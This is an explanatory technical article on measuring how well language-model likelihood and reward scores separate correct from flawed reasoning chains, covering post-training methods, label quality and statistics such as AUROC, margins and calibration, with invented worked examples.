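# How well likelihood and reward separate correct from incorrect reasoning in language models

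## Background on reasoning chains, likelihood and reward

Large language models solve many problems by writing out their reasoning before stating an answer. The reasoning and answer together form a *chain*. The model assigns a probability to each chain it writes, and it can do the same for chains from other sources. A *reward model* is a second model that gives a chain a score meant to reflect its quality. Researchers want to know whether either number tends to be higher for correct chains than for incorrect ones. The degree to which it is higher is called *separation*, and is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct chain outscores a random incorrect one.

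Likelihood has no built-in connection to correctness. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, errors included. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers may want a model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) makes a similar argument about reasoning, that pretraining can teach a model predictable patterns of reasoning with no systematic link to right answers, and that the link may appear only with *post-training*, the further training that developers add afterwards. The strength of that link has to be measured, and most measurements come from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose weights are public, since anyone who runs such a model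 can read its probabilities. The strongest commercial systems may behave differently.

### How a model gives a chain a probability

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a question and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a marker that ends the output. Because the draws are random, one question can lead to many different reasoning chains.

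The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, a model $\pi$ gives a chain $y$ for a question $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Products of hundreds of fractions are awkwardly small, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the *total log-likelihood*:

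$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

A token with probability 0.9 adds −0.11 to a chain's log-likelihood, and a token with probability 0.01 adds −4.6. Every token lowers the total, however obvious the token and however sound the reasoning, because the model always assigns some probability to the rest of its vocabulary and so no token has a probability of exactly 1. A chain of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.9 each therefore has a much lower total (about −105) than a chain of 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each (about −6.9).

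The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the *mean log-likelihood*:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses the mean because the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to minus the mean log-likelihood, so a low perplexity corresponds to a high mean. Unlike the total, the mean can rise when a chain gets longer, because adding a token raises it whenever that token's probability is above the geometric mean of the token probabilities so far.

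In real reasoning chains, total and mean log-probability can rank steps differently. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to score reasoning written by larger models. One short step, "But again, only some cases are covered", has eight tokens by their count. The first token has a log-probability of −6.69, or a chance of roughly 1 in 800, while one near the end has −0.11. The step's total is −17.2 and its mean is −2.15. A longer step of 67 tokens that also opens with "But again" has a mean of −0.41 and a total near −27. The short step scores higher by total and the long step scores higher by mean, but neither ranking depends on whether the mathematics is right.

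*Under the Influence* (2026), which compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, found that summed log-probability favours shorter sentences, and that dividing the sum by length replaces this bias with one that depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In its data, "himself" takes two tokens where the other reflexive pronouns take one.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives the question "Simplify 16/64" and produces four chains. The numbers in the table are invented. Researchers compare a post-trained model with an earlier *reference model*, usually the one training started from.

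| Chain | Reasoning | Answer | Tokens | Total, post-trained model | Mean, post-trained model | Total, reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divide both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 20 | −6.0 | −0.30 | −9.0 |
| B | Cancel the two sixes | 1/4 | 10 | −5.0 | −0.50 | −5.5 |
| C | Halve repeatedly (8/32, 4/16, 2/8), with a slip at the last step | 1/5 | 40 | −10.0 | −0.25 | −11.0 |
| D | Take 16 to go into 64 three times | 1/3 | 12 | −4.8 | −0.40 | −4.5 |

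The right answer is 1/4. Chains A and B both reach it, but B does so by cancelling digits, which is not a valid operation and works here by accident. An *answer label* depends only on the final answer, so it marks A and B as correct, while a *chain label* also requires valid steps, so it marks only A as correct.

Under the post-trained model, chain D has the highest total, with a probability of about 1 in 120. Chain C has the highest mean but by far the lowest total, with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, because it is 40 tokens long. Keeping the top-scoring chain would give a wrong answer under either score, and a different one for each.

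### Post-training and reward models

Post-training usually begins with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked solutions and learns to give their tokens a higher probability. The solutions may come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) studies the last case, in which developers sample chains from the model, keep those whose answers a checker accepts, and train the model on them. Further stages often follow. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an openly released reasoning model that went through imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, after the first stage, 70.7% after the second and 72.5% after the third. A longer run of the third stage raised the score to 78.1%.

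The preference stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with a single loss on the language model. The loss depends on how much each output's log-probability has changed from its value under the reference model, and training increases this change for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly carry more weight. The preferred output is not necessarily correct. In *Tulu 3* (2024), another open training recipe, GPT-4o rated the outputs for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the average rating determined which output was preferred.

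*Tulu 3* also introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes a chain, and a program checks the final answer against a known one. The model receives a fixed reward (10 in that work) for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model. This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

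RLVR today mostly runs on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of chains for one question and compares each chain's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. The result is the chain's *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in chains with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in chains with a negative one. If chains A to D formed one group, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1 and C and D get −1. Every token in a chain gets the chain's advantage, so training reinforces the cancelled sixes in B as much as the valid division in A.

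Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, points out that a model learns nothing from a group of chains that all get the same reward. All-or-nothing rewards therefore work only on behaviour the model already shows occasionally. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned to produce it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned to.

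Where no program can check the answer, developers can turn to a reward model. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that converts its internal representation of the question and chain into a single number $r(x,y)$. Training commonly uses pairs, with $y^{+}$ the better output and $y^{-}$ the worse, and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the better output leads by 2. Only the difference counts. Adding a constant to every reward for one question changes nothing, so this training gives no assurance that a reward of 3 means the same thing on two different questions.

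An *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole chain, and a *process reward model* scores each step. For chain C, a good process reward model would give high scores to the first three halvings and a low score to the last. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes ranking sampled chains and supplying rewards during reinforcement learning as the two main uses for such scores. A reward can also be computed from the language model itself. This *implicit reward* compares a chain's probability under the post-trained model with its probability under the reference model.

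### Why researchers ask about separation

The most direct reason to score reasoning chains is to choose among sampled answers. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N chains for a question, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PiCSAR* with six chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A perfect selector would have reached 72.8% accuracy, while a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, reached 46.3%. Their score, which adds the total log-likelihood of the reasoning to a separately computed log-probability of the answer, reached 53.3%. That is about a quarter of the way from the majority vote to perfect selection, without a reward model or an answer key.

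Scores can also be used to train models, where a flaw does more lasting damage because the next model learns from it. Some developers select training data by keeping the chains with the highest mean log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues found that four selection methods based on a model's token probabilities all favoured chains with longer steps. Likelihood can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *GeneralThinker* (2026) takes the reasoning a model has written, appends the known correct answer, and uses the log-probability of that answer as a reward. This gives a graded signal, whereas a checker gives only pass or fail. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that log-probability rewards did as well as pass-or-fail rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and also worked for long proofs, where checking a final answer doesn't help.

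Another reason is to judge whether training improved a model's reasoning. Accuracy alone can mislead, partly because it depends on the grader. Fetanat gave the same saved answers to several graders, and in mathematics five of them agreed to within 1.1 percentage points on how much GRPO had improved each model. But on programming tasks, the two language-model judges marked over 95% of the problems as solved within 32 attempts even for the untrained model, which left almost no room to detect a gain.

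Likelihood can also help show whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) took chains from a model after reinforcement learning and computed their perplexity under the base model it had started from. They were among the chains the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training had made existing reasoning more frequent and added little new. The test covered only two problems, with 16 chains from each model per problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by sampling. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. Before training, the model failed them when it always took the most probable next token, but it solved every one within 64 random attempts. It could already write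 correct chains, but its probabilities did not put them first. Clay and colleagues qualify this view, noting that when the reward gives partial credit along the way, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

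## What makes a reasoning chain correct

Measuring separation requires first labeling each chain correct or incorrect. For the four chains that simplify 16/64, answer labels and chain labels differ only on chain B, which reaches the right answer through an invalid step. This difference changes which score looks better. The table compares each correct chain with each incorrect one, using the post-trained model's likelihoods.

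| Score | AUROC with answer labels (A, B correct) | AUROC with chain labels (only A correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | 2 of 4 pairs, 0.50 | 1 of 3 pairs, 0.33 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 1 of 4 pairs, 0.25 | 2 of 3 pairs, 0.67 |

The same reversal can occur in any data set where flawed chains often reach correct answers, but these four chains are invented and so are not evidence about real models.

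Answer labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that two language models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The most common cause of these apparent errors was answers that mixed words with mathematics. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report which checker and version they used and how it is known to fail.

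### Coherent steps and valid derivations

A reasoning chain can be labeled correct by either of two standards for its steps. Steps are *locally coherent* if none of them contains a slip, a false premise or a misused rule. A derivation is *globally valid* if the steps together establish the answer. A problem in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how a chain can meet the first standard but not the second. Two positive integers *a* and *b* add up to 36, *a* divides *b*, and the task is to find the largest possible *a*. One chain tries *a* = *b*, gets 18 for both, checks that 18 divides 18, and answers 18. The answer is right and every statement is true, but the chain never rules out a larger *a*. It could do so by adding that a divisor of *b* cannot exceed *b*, so *a* is at most half of 36.

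Chain B fails both standards, while chain C is coherent until its last halving.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, studied how reinforcement learning affects coherence. They measured coherence because formally verifying many free-text solutions is impractical. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a smaller model than most in this literature, on GSM8K. GPT-4o then rewrote each solution in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. This version lists the quantities, states the facts as formulas, sets out the derivation and checks it. GPT-4o compared it with the problem and tagged any false premise, false rule, arithmetic error or formatting error.

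In one example, 40% of 200 students like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. A solution that adds 80 and 60 to get 140 does the arithmetic correctly but applies a false rule, because it double-counts the students who like both. The tags are also strict about omitted steps. In another example, a solution correctly finds that Alice paid $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, then states a price of $15 each without writing out the division. That omission counts as a false rule, although many teachers would let it pass.

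Samineni and colleagues counted a question as coherently solved if at least one sampled chain with a right answer had no tagged errors. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% met this test. The untrained model scored 0% by definition, since it had no right answers to those questions. The comparison is more useful on questions both models got right, where the trained model still did better, reaching up to 96%. However, the tagging was poor. GPT-4o chose the right tag for 57.8% of human-labelled solutions. The test set had 100 error-free solutions and 25 for each of the four error types, so always choosing "no error" would have scored 50%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning improves coherence and that this does not amount to validity. The experiment modestly supports the first claim. They did not measure validity, so the second is a warning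 about how to interpret the results.

### Lucky guesses and near misses

If answers and steps can each be right or wrong, there are four kinds of chain. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write several chains per question for problems from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A symbolic solver or a test run of the code determined whether the answer was right. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, gave the steps a validity score between 0 and 1. The groups look like this for the problem about *a* and *b*:

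| Group | What the chain does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near ideal | Writes *b* = *ka*, so *a*(1 + *k*) = 36, and notes that 1 + *k* is at least 2 | 18 |
| Near miss | Derives *a* = 36/2 = 18 in the same way, then reports the wrong number | 2 |
| Lucky guess | Tries *a* = *b* and finds that it works | 18 |
| Fully bad | Tries *a* = 12 and finds that it works, since 12 divides 24 | 12 |

The last two chains use the same method, and one of them started from a better guess.

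GRPO's pass-or-fail reward and the scores from two process reward models all correlated much more strongly with whether the answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. Near misses scored about as low as fully bad chains, and lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal ones. This was inevitable for the pass-or-fail reward, which is the answer label itself. The result is more informative for the process reward models, which are meant to score steps.

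How often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning depends on the problems and on the standard used to judge the reasoning. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate solutions to college-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and 16.98% of the responses had a right answer with a flawed derivation. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked 32 questions on which every right answer from a 4-billion-parameter model had rested on unsound steps. Stronger models from 2025 relied on unsound steps less often, in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the 32 questions were chosen for the smaller model's unsound reasoning on them.

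*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found almost no cases on MATH-500 where bad reasoning led to the right answer. It attributes this to the large number of possible answers to mathematical problems, which makes bad reasoning unlikely to reach the right one. An experiment by Mang and colleagues weakens that explanation. They made their model answer without any reasoning, and the right answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A model can evidently have some access to an answer without deriving it in its written steps, perhaps because it saw the problem in pretraining. Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but one had it compare solutions with a reference solution, while the other had it search for six specific flaws.

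Those six flaws vary considerably in seriousness. Mang and colleagues counted 131 instances in the 4-billion-parameter model's output. The largest group, with 34, is unchecked conditions, such as dividing by *x* without noting that *x* is not zero. A lenient grader would accept many of these. Another 22 are numerical coincidences, which they illustrate with the cancelled sixes of chain B. In 21 cases, which they call *miracle steps*, the chain reasons invalidly and then abruptly states the correct result.

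### Where chain labels come from

Human annotators can follow an unfamiliar argument, but they are slow and cannot judge some hard problems. Mang and colleagues had to drop four problems that were too difficult for their annotators or whose solutions they could not interpret with confidence. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of scientific and logical problems, three people annotated each solution, and the researchers kept only labels with majority support. They also removed solutions that annotators had approved despite a wrong final answer. In all, they discarded about 15% of the material. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but because the doubtful cases have been removed, a score may look better on such a set than it would on everything a model writes.

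Formal checks avoid disagreement between annotators, but they work only where every step has an exact meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, takes to solve mazes. A program replays each step a model writes and accepts the chain if all the operations are legal and lead to the goal. It can also detect a legal search followed by a path that the search did not produce, like the near miss that derives 18 and reports 2. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of people, objects and family relations, and accepted a chain only if both its steps and its answer matched a stored solution. Matching is stricter than replaying because it can reject a valid derivation that differs from the stored one.

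Most large studies of reasoning in ordinary mathematical prose need a language model as judge, and these judges vary widely in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an F1 score of 0.90 against the human labels of Mang and colleagues. F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are flawed with the share of flawed chains that the judge flags. Qwen3-4B, with the same list of flaws in its prompt, reached about 0.55 in a separate comparison. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that open models, even at 70 billion parameters, performed poorly at detecting faulty steps behind correct answers.

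*PRIME*'s 18 experts labelled both the final answer and the whole solution, so the two kinds of judgement can be compared directly. The test includes only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave inconsistent verdicts across eight checks, which makes it harder than everyday grading. Phi-4 judged 80.3% of the answers correctly but only 64.5% of the whole solutions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.5% of the answers and 88.6% of the whole solutions correctly. A researcher who validates a judge only on final answers will therefore overestimate how well it labels reasoning chains, by a wide margin if the judge is weak.

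Better labels can also make a trained model more accurate. *PRIME* trained Qwen3-14B-Base by rewarding it only for a correct answer with a sound derivation. On three sets of competition problems, its final accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points higher than that of the same model trained on answers alone.

### What label errors do to a measured AUROC

Suppose a score separates sound chains from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.80, and a fifth of the chains labelled correct are lucky guesses that score just like incorrect chains. In four-fifths of the comparisons the supposedly correct chain is sound and wins with probability 0.80. In the remaining fifth the comparison is a coin toss. The measured value is

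$$0.8\times 0.80+0.2\times 0.50=0.74.$$

Errors can occur on the other side too. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the chains labelled correct are really incorrect, a share $\delta$ of those labelled incorrect are really correct, and the mislabelled chains score like the group they belong to, then

$$\text{measured}-0.5=(1-\varepsilon-\delta)\,(\text{true}-0.5).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.385, the rate *TinyV* found among rejected responses, a true value of 0.80 is measured as 0.62. A weak result may therefore reflect a bad answer checker as much as a bad score.

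The formula fails if lucky guesses score like sound chains, as they did under the process reward models in the four-way comparison. Suppose there are 80 sound chains, 20 lucky guesses and 100 chains with wrong answers. If sound chains and lucky guesses have the same distribution of scores, and both outscore wrong-answer chains 80% of the time, answer labels give an AUROC of 0.80. Chain labels move the lucky guesses to the incorrect side, where sound chains outscore them only half the time, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. In the earlier case, where lucky guesses scored like incorrect chains, the same relabelling raises the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80. Comparing the two AUROCs on the same chains therefore gives some indication of whether a score depends on the steps or only on the answer.

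Testing how well a score separates correct from incorrect chains requires labels whose errors are unrelated to that score. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* notes that superficial cues can sway model judges. If a judge tends to approve smooth, conventional prose, and a language model also gives such prose a high probability, the labelling errors will make likelihood appear to separate the chains better than it does.

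### Chains that repair their own mistakes

Reasoning models often make an error, notice it and go back. Suppose chain C had continued after its error with "2/8 = 1/5. Wait, half of 8 is 4, so 2/8 = 1/4." Its answer would now be labeled correct, but the label for the chain depends on the convention used. Mang and colleagues told their judge not to count self-corrected errors, so the chain would pass. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) marks a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid, so the chain would fail if the prompt is read literally. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) takes the position of the first error from ProcessBench, a set of solutions with step labels, and treats every later step as incorrect. The correction itself would then count as an error, though the paper acknowledges that this convention may not reflect how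 reasoning really proceeds.

The strict rules suit written proofs, whose final text should contain no false lines, but they fit exploratory reasoning badly. Some developers deliberately train models to recover from errors. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) starts models with a flawed chain and rewards them for recovering the right answer. A more sensible test is to delete every withdrawn step and check whether the rest still establishes the answer. The repaired chain C passes because the three good halvings and the corrected one remain.

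A chain that changes course can still fail this test. Mang and colleagues describe a miracle step in which a chain sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line states the correct value, *x* = 73. With the wrong equation removed, nothing in the chain supports 73.

A chain's total log-likelihood includes the mistake, the "wait" and the correction, even if withdrawn steps are excluded when labeling it. A chain that corrects itself will therefore usually have a lower total than a direct solution, even when both should get the same label.

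## Statistics that measure separation

A simple way to measure separation is to take one correct chain and one incorrect chain and check which has the higher score. The *pairwise accuracy* is the share of such pairs in which the correct chain wins, with a tie counting as half a win. When the score is a likelihood, this is the *ranking accuracy*, and when it is a reward, the *reward accuracy*. Razin and colleagues compute it over a fixed list of preferred and rejected outputs. With sampled chains, researchers can use every possible pair instead. If $C$ is the set of correct chains, $W$ the set of incorrect ones and $s$ the score, the result is the AUROC:

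$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{w\in W}\Big(\mathbf 1[s(c)>s(w)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s(c)=s(w)]\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect chains tend to score higher, so reversing the sign of a score changes an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.75.

For the four chains that simplify 16/64, the AUROC with answer labels was 0.50 by total log-likelihood and 0.25 by mean log-likelihood. With chain labels, it was 0.33 by total log-likelihood and 0.67 by mean log-likelihood.

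The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and calculating that area is another way to get the same number. Suppose a program accepts every chain whose score is above a threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve plots the share of correct chains accepted so far (vertical axis) against the share of incorrect ones (horizontal axis). With answer labels and total log-likelihood, the program accepts D first, which moves the curve halfway to the right. Accepting B and A then moves it to the top, and accepting C moves it the rest of the way to the right. The area under the curve is 0.50.

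### Margins

Pairwise accuracy does not depend on how far apart two scores are. The *mean margin* does. It is the average score of the correct chains minus the average score of the incorrect ones. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this gap next to the AUROC for several confidence scores. For the running example the two statistics disagree:

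| Score | Labels | Average, correct | Average, incorrect | Mean margin | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | Answer | −5.50 | −7.40 | +1.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean log-likelihood | Answer | −0.400 | −0.325 | −0.075 | 0.25 |
| Total log-likelihood | Chain | −6.00 | −6.60 | +0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mean log-likelihood | Chain | −0.300 | −0.383 | +0.083 | 0.67 |

The total's AUROC never exceeds 0.50, but its margin is positive under both kinds of label because chain C's total of −10.0 pulls down the average for the incorrect chains. One extreme chain can dominate an average, whereas the AUROC depends only on how the totals rank and would be the same if chain C's total were −1,000.

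The *standardized margin* divides the mean margin by the typical spread of scores within the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_C-\bar s_W}{\sqrt{(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_W^2)/2}}.$$

$d$ can be used to compare scores that have different units. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, $d$ also determines the AUROC, which equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated diagnostic tests of this kind in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*. A $d$ of 1.90 corresponded to an AUROC of 0.91, and half that $d$ to an AUROC of 0.75. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so this formula can be wrong. In the running example, total log-likelihood with answer labels has a $d$ of 0.72, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.69, but the actual AUROC is 0.50.

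### Changes of scale

Applying a strictly increasing function to every score keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a margin can change in size and even in sign. With chain labels, A's total log-likelihood is 0.60 above the average of the other three chains. Exponentiating the totals gives probabilities of about 0.0025 for A and 0.0067, 0.00005 and 0.0082 for B, C and D. A is now 0.0025 below the average of the others, because the average of the probabilities depends mostly on the largest values. The AUROC is 0.33 on both scales.

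Rounding can change the AUROC because it can create ties, which a strictly increasing function cannot. Rounding the totals to whole numbers gives both B and D a total of −5, which raises the AUROC with answer labels from 0.50 to 0.63. The AUROC can also change when the same function is not applied to every chain. Dividing by the number of tokens divides the totals of chains with different lengths by different numbers, so total and mean log-likelihood can have quite different AUROCs. Mean log-likelihood and perplexity always rank chains in opposite orders, so the negative of perplexity has the same AUROC as mean log-likelihood.

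Margins matter when a later calculation uses the size of the scores, as reinforcement learning often does. Razin and colleagues call a reward model a *verifier with margin* $\delta$ if every correct chain outscores every incorrect chain for the same question by at least $\delta$. Such a model has a pairwise accuracy of 1, whatever the value of $\delta$. But multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies $\delta$ by 10 without changing any ranking, so a margin is hard to interpret without the spread of the scores.

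### Separation and calibration

A score meant as a probability can also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of chains scored 0.7 are correct, and likewise for other values. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Chains are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of correct chains, weighted by the number of chains in the bin. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports this error together with the AUROC and best-of-N accuracy.

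Neither calibration nor separation implies the other. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that gives every positive case a score slightly above 0.5 and every negative case a score slightly below it. This model separates the cases perfectly but is very badly calibrated. A model that gives every reasoning chain a score equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

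A chain's likelihood is the probability that the model writes exactly those tokens, not the probability that they are correct. Chain D's total corresponds to a 1 in 120 chance of writing its tokens. AUROC can still assess likelihood because it depends only on how the scores rank the chains. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for a similar reason, since the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale.

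Another common measure, the *Brier score*, is the mean squared difference between a chain's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for an incorrect one. It reflects both calibration and separation, so it can improve while separation gets worse. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) presents a method for predicting, while the model is still writing a chain, whether the chain will end in a right answer. On the 2025 AIME with a 14-billion-parameter model, one version of the method improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a moving average, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best simple baseline.

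### Comparisons within and across questions

When a data set has many questions, *pooled AUROC* compares chains from all the questions together, while *within-question AUROC* compares only chains for the same question and then averages over questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the two differ widely. On an easy question, nine of ten chains are correct and all ten score 1. On a hard question, one of ten is correct and all ten score 0. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.9 and the within-question AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

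The two questions together have 10 correct and 10 incorrect chains, which make 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect chain. In 81 pairs, a correct chain for the easy question scores higher than an incorrect chain for the hard one. In one pair, the only correct chain for the hard question scores lower than the only incorrect chain for the easy one. The other 18 pairs are ties between chains for the same question, and each counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, because the score identifies the easier question. Within each question all the scores are equal, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50 and the score cannot help choose among that question's chains.

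Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the pairwise accuracy on same-question pairs and on different-question pairs:

$$\text{pooled AUROC}=\frac{n_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}}+n_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{n_{\text{same}}+n_{\text{diff}}}.$$

In the example this is (18 × 0.50 + 82 × 0.988)/100. Adding questions shrinks the same-question pairs' share of the total. On the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used, which have 30 to 198 questions each, different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total on average. One of their confidence scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 but an accuracy of only 0.58 on same-question pairs. The difference can be much smaller. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks for a verifier that scores attempts to fix real software bugs.

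Pooling answers across questions is especially doubtful for reward models trained on pairs, because that training leaves the overall level of the rewards for each question arbitrary. Shifting those levels can greatly change the pooled AUROC but does not affect the within-question AUROC.

The same problem affects calibration. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its pooled AUROC is 0.95, but its within-question AUROC is 0.50.

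A similar pattern appeared across nine open-weight models and four benchmarks. Asking a model to rate its own answer as 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated confidence, with an error of 0.005 after rescaling, but the correct answer scored higher than the incorrect one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The probability that the model gave to the rating "1" had a calibration error of 0.030 but ordered 62.3% of pairs correctly. It also worked better for weighting votes. An ordinary majority vote needed an average of 18.6 reasoning chains to match the accuracy of ten chains weighted by this probability, compared with 11.1 to match ten weighted by the 0-or-1 rating.

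When averaging over questions, Zhou and colleagues give each question the same weight, while Taubenfeld and colleagues give each pair of correct and incorrect chains the same weight, so questions with an even split count for more. With 16 chains, an 8–8 split produces 64 pairs and a 15–1 split only 15. If questions are weighted equally, the two splits count the same, even though the AUROC for the 15–1 split is noisy because it depends entirely on where one chain ranks among the other 15. Taubenfeld and colleagues also give no credit for ties, so a constant score would get 0 instead of 0.5.

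Zhou and colleagues use the *cross-question C-index* to measure how well a score identifies easier questions. For each question, they compute the average score and the share of correct chains. The C-index is the chance that, of two questions with different shares, the one with the larger share has the higher average score, with ties again counting half. In the two-question example, it is 1. A score with a high C-index is useful for deciding which questions need more samples or a stronger model. The same score may not be useful for choosing which chain to keep, because the C-index does not depend on which chain within a question has which score.

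### Mixed questions

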